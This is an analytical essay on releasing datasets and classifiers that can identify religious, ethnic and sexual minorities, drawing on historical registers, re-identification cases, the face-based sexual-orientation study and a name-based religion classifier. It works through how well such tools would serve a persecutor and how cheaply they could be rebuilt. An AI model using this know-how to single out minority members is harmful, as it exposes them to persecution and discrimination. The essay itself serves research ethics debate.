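# Releasing data and tools that can identify minorities: open science and harm to the communities studied

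## What is at stake when data or tools can identify a minority?

Research on minorities often produces data or software that can identify their members. A health survey may record which participants are transgender. A program may guess from a surname or a photograph that someone is Muslim, Uyghur or gay. Religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and gender identity are sensitive attributes, meaning traits whose exposure can endanger a person. The degree of danger varies by country and over time.

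A team that has made such a dataset or program has to decide whether to release it, meaning to share the data, the trained model, the code or a detailed method outside the team. The norms of open science favour release, because sharing data, code and methods lets others check and reuse research. But a team that publishes openly cannot choose who uses the work.

Government statisticians faced this problem long before computer scientists did. The statistician William Seltzer and the historian Margo Anderson have documented how states used population records in deportations and genocides. One case in their *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001) is the Netherlands, which in the 1930s built a register that followed every resident "from cradle to grave" and kept each address up to date. In 1938 H. W. Methorst, the head of the national statistics office, praised it for simplifying municipal administration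 and opening new possibilities in social research. Germany invaded two years later. By early 1941 J. L. Lentz, who ran the registration office, had adapted the system to produce special registers of Jews and Roma. According to the Anne Frank House's *All Jews need to register*, clerks fixed a tab to the card of each registered Jew to make it quick to find, and by August they had counted 160,820 registrations, including people with only one or two Jewish grandparents. About 73 percent of Dutch Jews died, against 40 percent of Jews in Belgium and 25 percent in France. Jewish refugees in the Netherlands died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews, and Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that many of the refugees had avoided registering.

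The register's contribution to the Dutch death toll is less certain than that comparison suggests. Tammes (2009), in *Het belang van Jodenregistratie voor de vernietiging van joden*, compared 21 countries and areas under German occupation or allied with Germany and found no significant effect of registration by itself. In much of eastern Europe the killers had no register and relied on local police and neighbours to point Jews out, yet a larger share of Jews died there than in the Netherlands. Tammes also compared Dutch municipalities, which all kept the same kind of register, and found that survival varied widely between them.

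Neither comparison shows that the register was harmless. A moderate effect can easily go undetected in twenty-odd cases, and since every Dutch municipality took part, comparing them cannot reveal what would have happened without registration. Tammes accepts that the Dutch toll seems to be partly due to registration, because most Jews either received a summons at their registered address or were there when the police came for them. Most plausibly, a register greatly increases the power of a persecutor who already has a police force willing to use it, and adds much less otherwise. The designers of the Dutch register did not have persecution in mind, and it became dangerous because the government changed.

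### Four things a team might release

A population register is one kind of dangerous data. A research team today may hold any of four things, each of which puts different people at risk.

The most familiar kind of release is a set of records about known members of the group, such as survey answers, hospital files or photographs labelled with each person's ethnicity. The people in the records bear the risk of exposure, meaning that an employer, a relative or a prosecutor learns something they had told only a researcher. This risk can grow after the data have been collected. *Navigating data sharing in research* (Lewis, Clayton and colleagues, 2026) describes how a network of ten American research sites handled this while it was gathering genetic data and health records. During the study, the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, a number of states banned gender-affirming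 care, and the Department of Justice subpoenaed identifying patient information from clinics that provide such care. The network decided not to extract the medical codes for elective abortion or gender transition from its participants' records.

A classifier is a program that assigns people to categories based on their names, faces, writing or other data. Researchers train it on data from people whose category they know, and users can then apply it to people whose category nobody has recorded. The best-known example guesses sexual orientation from photographs of faces. Such a program puts at risk everyone whose picture, name or posts a hostile user can obtain, and hardly any of them will have taken part in the research. Some are exposed by a correct guess. People the program mislabels face the same treatment, and a man wrongly labelled gay may find it very hard to prove otherwise to a police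 officer or his family. Publishing the labelled records without the classifier does not remove this risk, since anyone with moderate skill can use them to train a new one.

A team may also keep the program and records private and publish only how it trained the model and which features of a name or writing style separated the groups. A reader then needs data, skill and some money to rebuild the tool. The risk depends on the uplift, meaning what the release lets a hostile user do that the user could not do already. A state security service that holds identity photographs and a list of a minority's members probably needs little help from a journal article. A small vigilante group might be able to run a finished program but not build one from a description. Debates about misuse are therefore usually unproductive unless the participants specify who the misuser is.

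Finally, aggregate findings, such as counts, averages and maps, may put a minority at risk even though they name nobody and statistical offices have generally regarded them as safe to publish. The main reason to think so is the US Census Bureau's conduct in the Second World War. In early 1942 the Bureau gave the army counts of Japanese Americans for each census tract, and later maps showing how many lived on each city block, to help force them out of their homes on the West Coast and into camps. Kenneth Prewitt, who directed the Bureau half a century later, said in LAist's *Yes, the Census Bureau Helped Make the Japanese American Internment Possible* that the figures "revealed no one's individual identity" but did show which blocks to go to.

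Seltzer and Anderson call such material mesodata, meaning tables for areas so small that someone can use them to plan operations on the ground. National totals are rarely useful for this, but a single number for a village may be enough to plan an operation there.

The Bureau also handed over names, though apparently not many. In 1943 it gave the Secret Service a list of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area. Scientific American's *The U.S. Census Bureau Gave Up Names of Japanese-Americans in WW II* reports that the Bureau provided the list seven days after the request, and that this was legal because Congress had suspended the confidentiality of census records the year before. The list had 79 names, according to the Los Angeles Times (2007). No lists for other parts of the country have been found. On the surviving evidence, the anonymous maps probably did far more harm than the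 names.

The issue returned after the attacks of September 2001, when the Bureau gave the Department of Homeland Security counts of Arab Americans by postal code. A Bureau official later said that the figures were already public, in which case supplying them would have added little to what the department could find out itself. Anderson and Seltzer still object in *Discussion*, a 2006 comment in a statistics journal. They accept that official statistics always help some people and hurt others, for example when a government uses them to divide up money. But they think using ancestry tables to target a group is different, because it turns a statistical system into a surveillance system. They want statistical offices to treat small-area tables as a risk in themselves, whereas the usual rules protect only individual records.

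Aggregate findings can also do harm without any operation on the ground. A published link between a group and a disease, a crime rate or a test score can stigmatize every member. Lewis and colleagues note that this worry is strongest among communities that researchers have mistreated before, such as Black, Indigenous and disabled people. They add that researchers may not notice the harm they cause, or may disagree about whether it is a harm.

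### Why removing names does not settle the matter

The usual precaution before releasing data is to de-identify it by removing names and other direct identifiers. This often fails because someone re-identifies the data, working out which person a record describes.

In the mid-1990s a Massachusetts agency released the health records of state employees without names or addresses, but with each person's sex, date of birth and postal (ZIP) code. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter roll for the city of Cambridge for 20 dollars. It listed six people with the same birth date as the state's governor, William Weld. Three of them were men, and only one of the three lived in Weld's ZIP code. Sweeney used this to find the governor's medical record, which she mailed to his office. She later estimated that sex, date of birth and ZIP code together probably single out 87 percent of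 Americans, according to *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024).

Removing the date of birth would have stopped that attack, but almost any detailed record can identify the person it describes. *Understanding and managing informational risk*, a section of Matthew Salganik's social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, gives the example of Netflix, which published 100 million film ratings from nearly 500,000 members without their names. Two computer scientists soon showed that someone who knew a few of a member's ratings, from conversation or a public review site, could find that member's record and read the rest. A closeted lesbian joined a lawsuit against the company, arguing that a person's film history can reveal their sexuality. New York's taxi records listed times, places and fares and did not appear to be about people, but an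 analyst used them to trace late-night customers of a strip club to the addresses where they got out. The method would work equally well for visitors to a clinic or a mosque.

Better de-identification can reduce this danger, but some harms do not require anyone to find a particular record. Fioretto and colleagues give an example in which a data holder blurs ages and postal codes until every person looks the same as at least three others. An outsider who knows that four acquaintances are in the file cannot tell which row belongs to whom, but if all four rows show a middling credit score, the outsider learns the score of all four. The harm would be much worse if that column held religion or HIV status.

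Data can also reveal things about people who were never in it. The standard example is the research that linked smoking to lung cancer. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) describes a large American study that followed volunteers from 1952 to 1972. Anyone who knows its result can be nearly certain that smoking has greatly raised the lung cancer risk of a chain smoker born in the 1980s, after the study ended. Because of the finding, an insurer may charge that smoker more, and the smoker may quit. Deleting every name in the study, or all of any one volunteer's records, would change neither outcome.

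Re-identification causes individual harm to people whose records are in the data, while group harm affects people because they belong to a group, even if they never took part in the study. Privacy techniques address individual harm. Even differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one person's record can affect a published result, deliberately preserves general patterns, because finding them is the purpose of the study. In an experiment in *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy (2010)*, a classifier built from protected data was about as accurate for people outside the data as for people in it. This did not violate anyone's privacy in the formal sense, but the paper argues that an attacker who is confident of having learned a stranger's secret does not care whether the stranger contributed to the study.

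The smoking example is a favorable one for research because smokers can use the finding to protect their health, and most people would say that the knowledge was worth the higher premiums. People learn nothing new about themselves from a tool that infers their religion or sexual orientation from a photograph, so any benefits of the tool have to come in some other way.

### The case for open science

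Withholding data is not a safe default either, because secrecy can also do harm, most plainly by leaving errors undetected. *A dataset without a code book* (Khan, Hirsch and Zeltzer-Zubida, 2024) begins its review of the arguments for open data with the point that published articles seldom contain enough information for a reader to repeat the analysis, so mistakes and convenient choices stay hidden. With the data, another team can rerun the work, try different assumptions, and look at the cases that did not fit. This matters more than usual in research on minorities, because a false finding about a group can stigmatise it as much as a true one.

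Sharing also lets other teams use existing data to answer new questions, which saves money and spares participants. A small minority has few members to recruit, so without sharing, the same people may have to describe the same assault or illness to several research teams, and each new round of collection creates another sensitive file that somebody could steal. Sharing is fairer to researchers too, because large datasets are expensive. Khan and colleagues point out that if only the institutions that can pay for such data may use them, those institutions gain a lasting advantage and the range of questions narrows. Taxpayers have often paid for the data, which is another reason to share them.

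Arguments of this kind have persuaded research funders. The US National Institutes of Health now requires applicants whose projects will generate scientific data to submit a plan for managing and sharing the data. Salganik quotes a British parliamentary report that would make full disclosure the default "unless there is a strong reason otherwise". He thinks arguments that count only the possible harms of release are one-sided. For many datasets he favours restricted access, which means sharing only with approved users, for approved purposes, under conditions. He also concedes that experienced people have repeatedly misjudged the risk of what they published, and that much of that data is still online.

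Khan and colleagues are more sceptical about open data, at least in their own field. Two of them conducted long interviews and observations for a book on sexual violence. They argue that making this material widely accessible would have interfered with gathering it and made the findings less reliable, and that a version with enough detail removed to protect the participants would have been useless for replication. They add that the open science movement has produced surprisingly little evidence that open data delivers the benefits its supporters expect. They still wanted readers to have some assurance that the book was accurate, and they point to a different kind of check, which involves hiring someone to compare the book's claims with the field notes and transcripts. This can catch errors without exposing participants to the public, but it doesn't help a researcher at a poorer university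 who would like to use the material.

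## How well can a classifier pick out members of a minority?

The danger of releasing a classifier depends partly on how often it is right, and published accuracy figures are easy to misread. Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski (2018), two researchers at Stanford University, reported that their program guessed sexual orientation from faces better than human judges did. People still disagree about what the program detected and whether the researchers should have published.

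### Telling two people apart

The researchers started with 130,741 public photographs from an American dating site and kept those that showed a single face, large and clear enough to analyse. That left 35,326 photographs of 14,776 people, half of them gay and half straight, according to KQED's *Study Claiming AI Can Detect Sexual Orientation Cleared for Publication*. Everyone in the sample was white and had described themselves as gay or straight.

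Wang and Kosinski used an existing face-recognition system, VGG-Face, which other researchers had trained to recognise celebrities. It turns any face into a list of 4,096 numbers. They then trained a simple statistical model to find which patterns in those numbers went with being gay, and tested it on photographs it had not learned from.

Given one photograph of a gay man and one of a straight man, the model picked out the gay man 81 percent of the time. For women the figure was 71 percent. With five photographs of each person, the figures rose to 91 and 83 percent. Human judges scored 61 percent for men and 54 percent for women, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

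Each of these figures is an AUC, short for "area under the curve", which measures how often the program can tell which is which when given one gay person and one straight person. A figure of 81 percent does not mean that 81 percent of the men the program flags are gay, or that it would label 81 percent of a crowd correctly. Someone searching for gay men would not have them already paired with straight men.

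Critics soon pointed out that if 7 percent of people are gay, a program that calls everybody straight is right 93 percent of the time, which sounds better than 91. *Author Note*, Kosinski and Wang's reply to critics, last updated in 2022, accepts the arithmetic but says that raw accuracy is the wrong measure. They are right about this, because such a program identifies no gay people. Someone searching for members of a group cares about precision, the share of flagged people who belong to the group, and recall, the share of the group's members who get flagged. Both depend on how many people the user flags, and precision also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of the population that belongs to the group.

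### Searching a crowd

Kosinski and Wang give an example with 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. The program scores each man about as accurately as it did with five photographs per person, and the user flags the men with the highest scores. They give the number of gay men among those flagged at three cut-offs, and the other columns are calculated from those numbers.

| Men flagged | Gay | Straight | Precision | Recall |
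|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 9 | 1 | 9/10 = 90% | 9/70 = 13% |
| Top 30 | 23 | 7 | 23/30 = 77% | 23/70 = 33% |
| Top 100 | 47 | 53 | 47/100 = 47% | 47/70 = 67% |

Choosing men at random would give a precision of 7 percent, so the program does much better than chance at every cut-off. A user who flags only a few men will usually be right about them but will miss most of the gay men in the group. Flagging 100 finds two thirds of the gay men but wrongly labels 53 straight men. Even a perfect program would mislabel 30 straight men if it had to flag 100, because only 70 of the men are gay.

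Many minorities have a base rate much lower than 7 percent. Suppose that a test catches 80 percent of a group's members and wrongly flags 20 percent of everyone else. (If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves of equal width, such a test would get about 88 percent of pairs right, between the study's one-photograph and five-photograph results for men.) In a town of 10,000 people with 100 members, it flags 80 members and 1,980 of the 9,900 other people. Its precision is therefore 80 out of 2,060, or about 4 percent.

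The same test is more precise when members make up a larger share of the population. If 700 of the 10,000 people were members, it would flag 560 of them and 1,860 others, a precision of 23 percent. If half the town were members, as in the dating-site sample, precision would be 80 percent. A flag multiplies the odds of membership by the recall divided by the false alarm rate, which here is 80 divided by 20, or four. Odds of 1 to 99 become 4 to 99, or about a 4 percent chance. For half of the flags to be right in the town with 100 members, the test would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1 percent of non-members while still catching 80 percent of members.

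Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) criticized the study in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, arguing that because gay people are a minority, a classifier would have to be very accurate to be useful in the general population. They also suggested that such programs should report a third category for uncertain cases.

The 4 percent figure is not very reassuring, because it applies to one cut-off and a user can choose a stricter one. In the paper's example, the ten highest scores belonged to 9 of the 70 gay men and one of the 930 straight men. At those rates, the program would flag about 13 members and 11 other people in the town with 100 members, so more than half of the flags would be right. This estimate is shaky because it rests on a single wrongly flagged man, but it shows that a rare group is not safe just because a looser search would produce mostly errors.

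A hostile user can also raise the base rate by choosing whom to scan. If the police photograph people leaving a bar, and one in five of them is gay, half of those the test flags as gay will be gay, compared with 4 percent in the town.

A persecutor also may not need good precision. The invented test cuts a list of 10,000 people to 2,060 and keeps 80 of the 100 members. A police force that can search phones or question neighbours could use it as a first step, leaving about a fifth as many people to investigate. Someone who mainly wants to frighten the group may not care about mistakes. The 1,980 people wrongly flagged would suffer too, so a bad classifier could do more damage than a good one if a government trusts it.

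There is a stronger reason to doubt that the study's figures would hold for the people a persecutor most wants to find. The program learned from dating-site users who were open about their sexuality and had an obvious reason to signal it. JR Thorpe's article in Bustle quotes Jim Halloran of the LGBTQ media advocacy group GLAAD as saying that the technology had merely found a pattern in "a small subset of out white gay and lesbian people on dating sites". A man who hides his sexuality from his family may well choose his photographs to hide it too. Kosinski and Wang call relying on a dating site a serious limitation. They reply that the model did about as well on Facebook profile pictures, but the gay men in those pictures were also open about their sexuality.

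### Face shape or presentation

Whether such a program would work on identity photographs or street cameras depends on what it has learned to detect. Wang and Kosinski thought that much of what it detected was the shape of the face. In their sample, gay men tended to have narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men, while lesbians tended to have larger jaws and smaller foreheads than straight women. They linked this to the prenatal hormone theory, in which unusual exposure to male hormones in the womb influences both sexual orientation and the face. They accepted that grooming also differed. But a model using only the outline of the face, which is hard to change by shaving or wearing makeup, still got over 70 percent of pairs right for men and over 60 percent for women.

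Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell, researchers at Google, and Todorov, a psychologist at Princeton, offered a simpler explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They surveyed 8,000 Americans with 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits. Lesbians wore much less eyeshadow than straight women. Gay men and lesbians were more likely than their straight counterparts to wear glasses and to say they liked how they looked in them. Young straight men were more likely than young gay men to have beards.

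They then used the answers to build a rival classifier. Given a lesbian and a straight woman, it labeled the one who wore eyeshadow as straight, and chose at random if both or neither did. This was right 63 percent of the time. Adding six more questions, about things like hair length, lipstick and working outdoors, raised the figure to 70 percent, compared with 71 percent for the face program using one photograph. They did not report an equivalent figure for men, for whom the face program had done better.

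Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggested a different explanation for the result for outlines, the angle of the camera. A selfie taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger and the forehead smaller. If straight men tend to hold the phone low and straight women tend to hold it high, the program would register this difference in habit as "masculine" and "feminine" face shapes. VGG-Face is supposed to ignore pose and expression, but it does not do so completely. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, trained a classifier on VGG-Face's output, and it could tell a happy expression from a neutral one 92 percent of the time.

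They also doubted that the Facebook test settled anything, because people choose their Facebook pictures too. In an earlier study, human judges identified gay men with about 58 percent accuracy from pictures the men had posted themselves, but with only 52 percent accuracy from pictures that friends had posted.

Kosinski and Wang reply that the privacy threat would remain even if grooming and fashion explained the whole difference. People make many of these choices without thinking, and someone who wanted to remove every revealing sign might have to change how they live. This is a good defence of the warning, though it gives up the claim about biology.

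In *A Replication Study*, a master's dissertation at the University of Pretoria, Leuner (2018) tested several of these explanations with 20,910 new photographs of people from many countries. His version of the model got 68 percent of pairs right for men and 77 percent for women from one photograph, and 78 and 88 percent from three. He then balanced the sample so that half the men in each group had facial hair, and separately so that half wore glasses. The model's accuracy for men barely changed in either test, so neither facial hair nor glasses can explain most of it. The angle of the head had at most a weak correlation with sexual orientation, although he had already discarded photographs with large angles. He also ran his models on two portraits of each of the three critics, who had changed their glasses, makeup, facial hair and camera angle to look more stereotypically gay or straight.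 Each model gave both portraits of the same person the same label, but six portraits are too few to show much.

In his most telling test, Leuner reduced each photograph to a grid of 25 coloured squares, in which no feature of the face is visible. A model trained on these grids got 63 percent of pairs right for men and 72 percent for women, about the same as a model that used only the positions of facial features. This suggests that something other than face shape explains the accuracy. Leuner also found that the outline of the face was among the worst predictors, whereas Wang and Kosinski had found it among the best, which is a problem for a theory based on jaw shape and hormones.

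All of Leuner's photographs of straight people came from a general dating site, while more than 90 percent of the photographs of gay people that he downloaded came from sites for gay men or gay women only. He mentions that websites may compress images differently and that a program could detect the traces. His models may therefore have learned, in part, to recognize which website a picture came from.

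A later replication avoids this problem by taking both groups from a single American dating site. Dawei Wang, who is not the Wang of the original study, published it in a psychology journal as *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022). His doctoral dissertation, *Where Do We Come From?* (2022), gives a fuller account. It reports an AUC of 0.66 for men and 0.70 for women, averaging over however many pictures each person had. For people with five pictures, the AUC was about 0.80 for men and 0.73 for women.

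He then covered the middle of each photograph with a larger and larger rectangle. The program still did better than chance with no jaw visible, both when only a thin border was left, about 3 percent of the picture, and when he blurred the whole photograph into a single dot of colour.

Dawei Wang also helped to explain why the average straight man in the original study had a darker face than the average gay man. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that testosterone might darken the skin. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues proposed sunlight, because they found that straight men were 29 percent more likely to work outdoors. Dawei Wang measured the background separately from the face and found that the backgrounds of gay men's pictures were also brighter, by a similar amount. This suggests that much of the difference in skin tone came from lighting, filters or where people took their pictures.

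Face shape may still contribute. Dawei Wang thinks that both shape and presentation probably play a part, and that dating photographs cannot separate them. Standardised laboratory pictures could. Until someone runs that test on a large sample, the evidence favours presentation as a large part of the explanation. A program that relies on presentation would probably do worse on passport photographs, where everyone faces the camera in the same light. But presentation is hard to hide. Wang points out that people who blur or cover their faces online can still give themselves away through the rest of the picture.

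The size of the effect is also in doubt. Neither replication came near the original 81 percent for men from one photograph. If the true figure is about 67 percent, then under the same bell-curve assumption, a cut-off that catches 62 percent of gay men would wrongly flag 38 percent of straight men. A flag would multiply the odds that someone is a member by only 1.6, and in the town with 100 members, fewer than 2 percent of the people flagged would be members.

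Gelman's *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* (2024), a blog post, relays a more serious challenge from psychologists who wished to remain anonymous. They took the data that Wang and Kosinski had posted online, shuffled the records five million times, and each time selected a sample using the procedure described in the original paper. Every sample contained between 3,994 and 4,110 gay men, whereas the paper reports 3,947. When they shuffled a later version of the data and retrained the model, every AUC was below 0.57. They concluded that someone had arranged the data by hand.

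Gelman did not rerun the analysis, and he does not think this is the only possible conclusion. An error in the shuffling could also produce a score close to 0.5, for example by separating the faces from their labels. The two replications used other photographs and found clearly higher scores, so the basic finding does not depend on the disputed file. The original figures might depend on it, so it is safer to rely on the replications until somebody explains the discrepancy.

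### The dispute over publishing

The Human Rights Campaign, the largest LGBTQ civil rights organisation in the United States, and GLAAD condemned the study within days of the first reports. Their joint statement, which Towleroad reprinted, called on Stanford and responsible media to expose "dangerous and flawed research". They called it junk science and said it could become a weapon. Both charges can be true, because a classifier that produces many false positives can still harm the people it labels. In PinkNews' *Artificial Intelligence that can tell if you're gay is 'dangerous and flawed'* (2017), Halloran named both straight people whom the program wrongly outs and gay people for whom coming out is dangerous. The two groups said they had raised their concerns with the researchers months earlier and nobody had followed up.

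The authors replied that the groups had dismissed the findings without properly assessing the science, and had done "a great disservice to the LGBTQ community". Some people in that community supported the authors. Alex Bollinger, a writer at LGBTQ Nation, called the groups' statement silly and asked for "curiosity instead of judgment". Deciding who is entitled to represent the people at risk is difficult.

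Before printing the paper, the American Psychological Association, which publishes the journal, also reviewed the researchers' documents to confirm that Stanford's institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people, had properly vetted the study. KQED reports that the paper passed. The review settled whether the researchers had followed the ethical rules for research, but those rules may not cover harm to people outside the study.

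The researchers defend their work mainly as a warning. They say the results disturbed them and that they spent a long time considering whether to publish them. They went ahead because companies and governments already had face-recognition software and billions of photographs, and they believed the people at risk deserved to know. They insist that they did not build a "privacy-invading tool", and that they gave no advantage to anyone who wanted to misuse the technology because they used standard software and methods.

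Kosinski and Wang also point to a precedent. In 2013 Kosinski published a paper showing that a program could infer intimate traits from people's Facebook likes, which were public by default. They say Facebook hid those likes within weeks. If the paper caused the change, it is a good example of an effective warning, because one company could remove the danger by changing a setting. Faces are harder to protect, since Kosinski and Wang write that few people would be willing to cover theirs and that even the best laws are unlikely to stop hackers or foreign intelligence services. They conclude that safety has to come from tolerance and human rights. That may be true, but it weakens their argument that publication lets people take "preventive measures", since they name hardly any that an individual could take.

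Their evidence that others were already doing this is weaker than they suggest. They cite patents and press reports about companies that claim to read character from faces. A patent shows that somebody had the idea, and perhaps hoped to sell it, but not that a working detector of sexual orientation was in use.

The researchers' claim to have built nothing is also too strong, since they trained a classifier to sort gay faces from straight ones. They can fairly say that every component was already available, so a competent programmer could have done the same without them. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected that people publish such work as a warning and "then they explain in explicit detail how you would create such a system". The disagreement is about how much publication helps someone who wants to build one. Even a state agency that had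 no need of the method might have learned that the project was worth funding, and Todorov has argued that merely discussing the possibility could encourage repressive governments to try.

The paper leaves out some details, including the name of the dating site. Kosinski told The Economist that this omission was deliberate. A post on a statistics blog, *Amateurs, dilettantes, hacks, cowboys, clones* (2017), calls it probably the biggest fault in the paper, because readers can't judge where the data came from.

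With the permission of Stanford's review board, Wang and Kosinski posted anonymised data and the code to analyse them. The file describes each face as a list of numbers. Wang and Kosinski removed some variables, including the positions of facial features, added a little random noise to the rest, and reordered the face data to protect the people in the file. If they changed the order of the numbers within each list, a model trained on the file would not work on new photographs until someone worked out the original order. The terms allow people to use the data only to replicate the study. Gelman disliked this condition because he thinks other researchers should be able to build on existing data.

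The posted file allowed outsiders to challenge the results, as supporters of open science would hope. But the changes to the data made the challenge harder to settle, because the authors had warned that the altered data might give slightly different results from the paper. The fall in AUC from 0.81 to below 0.57 is far more than slight, but only someone with the original data can determine the cause.

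## Who gains from publication: persecutors, or the minorities themselves?

The uplift test measures how much a release adds to what a particular hostile user can already do, whether by lowering cost or by improving speed or accuracy. A dangerous tool gives little uplift to someone who already has one as good, though even a mediocre tool may greatly help someone who has none. The same comparison applies to the people a release is supposed to help, such as a researcher who suspects that a welfare scheme has overlooked a minority but cannot tell who belongs to that minority.

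### Sorting names by religion

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2023), in *It's All in the Name*, built a classifier that uses the spelling of a South Asian name to predict whether the person is Muslim. They trained it on a 2006 survey of more than 115,000 rural Indian households, which recorded names and stated religion. The classifier learns which short runs of letters are more common in Muslims' names. Muslim names in India mostly come from Arabic, Persian and Turkish, while other Indian names mostly come from Sanskrit or the Dravidian languages, so their spellings differ. The letters F, Q and Z and the ending "uddin" suggest a Muslim name, while P and V suggest a non-Muslim one. Because it works from letters, the classifier can also handle names that were not in the survey.

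The paper reports accuracy as an F1 score, a kind of average of precision and recall that is low if either is low. The score was about 96 percent for people with a first and last name, and about 85 percent for those with only a first name. Adding a parent's or spouse's name helped, especially for people with only a first name.

The supplement to Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's *It's All in the Name* reports precision and recall separately for versions of the program that combine the two names. On a sample of 20,000 household heads in Uttar Pradesh, India, the best version found about 2,550 of the 2,663 Muslims and wrongly flagged about 130 of the 17,337 other people, for a recall of 96 percent and a precision of 95 percent. Two annotators had labelled this sample by reading the names, so these figures measure how well the program agrees with a human reader. On the survey data, where people had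 stated their own religion, recall was also 96 percent and precision was 93 percent.

The name classifier is far more accurate than programs that guess sexual orientation from faces. At the Uttar Pradesh rates, a flag from the classifier multiplies the odds that a person is Muslim by almost 130. If the replications are right, a program that guesses from one photograph whether a man is gay multiplies the odds by about 1.6. Even in a town where one person in 100 is Muslim, more than half of the people the name classifier flags would be Muslim.

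Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi used the program to measure how well Indian politics represents Muslims, applying it to records of about 445,000 candidacies in national and state elections from 1962 to 2021. In national elections, the Muslim share of candidates rose in line with the Muslim share of the population, but Muslim candidates' share of the vote stayed flat and their share of seats fell. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi suggest that Muslim candidates may have split the vote among themselves. Muslims were also underrepresented in state assemblies, though by less.

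### Who needs a program to read names?

The authors argue that the program gives hostile users almost nothing, whereas Kosinski and Wang defended publication as a warning. Indians already know what names signify about religion, so a landlord or employer who wants to exclude Muslims does not need an algorithm. Rioters can pick Muslims out of public lists by hand, and the government has census data on religion. But researchers can use the program to expose discrimination, so the authors expect the benefits to outweigh the harm.

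The argument that the program reveals nothing new holds for the landlord, who has one name to read, but it is weaker for anyone with a long list. The paper's case for the program is that reading names by hand has kept studies of religion small or coarse. If that work is too slow for researchers, it is also too slow for some of the people who would misuse the results. The tabs that Dutch clerks fixed to Jews' cards also added no information, but they saved the clerks time.

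The sample from Uttar Pradesh came from a public list of more than 25 million households. If a clerk needs five seconds for each name, reading the whole list would take roughly 35,000 hours, or a month's work for 200 clerks. The classifier processes at least 50,000 names a second and would finish in under nine minutes. Name2community, an older public program that looks names up in a reference list, processed 0.4 names a second in the paper's tests. It would take two years on one computer and leave more than a third of the names unclassified.

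How much this matters depends on the user. It makes little difference to a mob, because a typical Indian polling station covers about 1,000 people, one person could read that many names in an hour and a half, and neighbours often know each other's religion anyway.

A national government can afford 200 clerks, and may not need them if it is willing to open its census records. But a district official or a ruling party may have no access to individual census answers, while anyone can get the electoral roll. Clerks also know what they are compiling, and some might refuse or tell a newspaper. A single programmer could do the same job in an afternoon without anyone else knowing.

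Companies may gain the most. An online letting agency or a lender with a million applicants would find it expensive and risky to have staff record everyone's religion, but it could add a religion score to an automated decision at almost no cost. Rejected applicants would probably never find out why.

These comparisons are between having such a program and not having one, but a publication decision depends on whether the user could build the program without the paper. Here Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi have a better defence than the one they give. Their two annotators agreed on 99.91 percent of the names, so anyone who knows Indian names well can produce training data. Labelling 20,000 names at five seconds each would take about 28 hours. That is fewer names than Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi trained on, but probably enough for a usable program. The 2020 version of *It's All in the Name* found that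 two simple statistical methods did better overall than a neural network, so the programming is not difficult either. A company with one competent programmer could probably build its own version in a week or two, so publication mostly saves it the trouble of finding out whether the idea works.

The release seems to help a mob or a national government very little, and a company or a local official modestly. The paper does not measure this effect, and the journal's reviewers apparently did not ask for a measurement. Researchers probably gained more, because few of them can hire 200 clerks. One team has already used a version of the program to infer the religion of all 25 million households in Uttar Pradesh and study how villages provide public services.

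### The objection to sorting names at all

Some objections to name classifiers don't depend on who gains from their publication. In *Secularism's Names*, Copeman discusses earlier classifiers, including Name2community and others that British epidemiologists built to study the health of South Asian groups. He writes that such projects will remind some people of colonial rule, which controlled the population by classifying it and required everyone to fit one category or another.

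Many names do not clearly indicate a person's religion or caste. Members of the Meo community in north India have names such as Ram Khan, which combines a Hindu first name with a Muslim surname. The surname Chaudhary may belong to a Hindu or a Muslim, and Kumar and Singh usually do not reveal a person's caste.

Copeman did his fieldwork among activists who choose such names on purpose. The Tarksheel organisation, a rationalist group in Punjab, requires its members to drop their caste surnames. An activist in Delhi who is Dalit, the group at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, uses only one name. He told Copeman that if enough people confused others in this way, caste discrimination would go away.

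A better classifier works against people who hide their community by dropping their surname or using an ambiguous name. Name2community left ambiguous names unclassified, but Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi's program assigns everyone to a category. It is also more accurate when it has a parent's name, which can reveal the community of someone who has dropped his own surname.

The people who build these programs have a reasonable reply. Name2community's developer wanted to study inequality between religious communities, and Copeman accepts that nobody claims such programs are always right. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi ask users to treat their results as probabilities. The activists also care about discrimination, and the evidence Copeman cites for it comes from researchers who used names as markers of caste and religion. These researchers answered job advertisements with equally good CVs under different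 names, and employers were far less likely to reply to applicants with Dalit or Muslim names.

That experiment used invented applicants, so it did not have to classify any real person. Where such experiments are possible, they are the safest way to detect discrimination. But they cannot show whether Muslim households received their share of welfare payments over the past ten years, because that requires working out which households were Muslim.

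### What general AI models change

Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi needed labelled names for training. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, have made that step unnecessary for many groups. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, Dasanaike (2026) gave models a person's name and county and asked for the person's race. The main test used 10,000 Florida voters, split equally among White, Black, Hispanic and Asian people. Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash was right 83.8 percent of the time, against 78.0 percent for a standard method that combines full names with census data.

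Dasanaike also compared 35 models on smaller samples from four states. Thirty beat the surname-only version of the standard method in every state, and anyone can download eleven of those thirty and run them privately.

The same approach works in other countries. Lebanon's voter file records religious sect, and Gemini picked the correct sect out of seven for 66.5 percent of a balanced sample, compared with 14 percent for random guessing. It correctly classified 97 percent of Armenian Orthodox voters but only 34 percent of Greek Catholics, whose names resemble those of other Christians. India reserves some seats in parliament and state assemblies for disadvantaged castes and others for Indigenous tribes. Gemini identified which group the members in these seats belonged to from their names alone in all but one of 131 cases.

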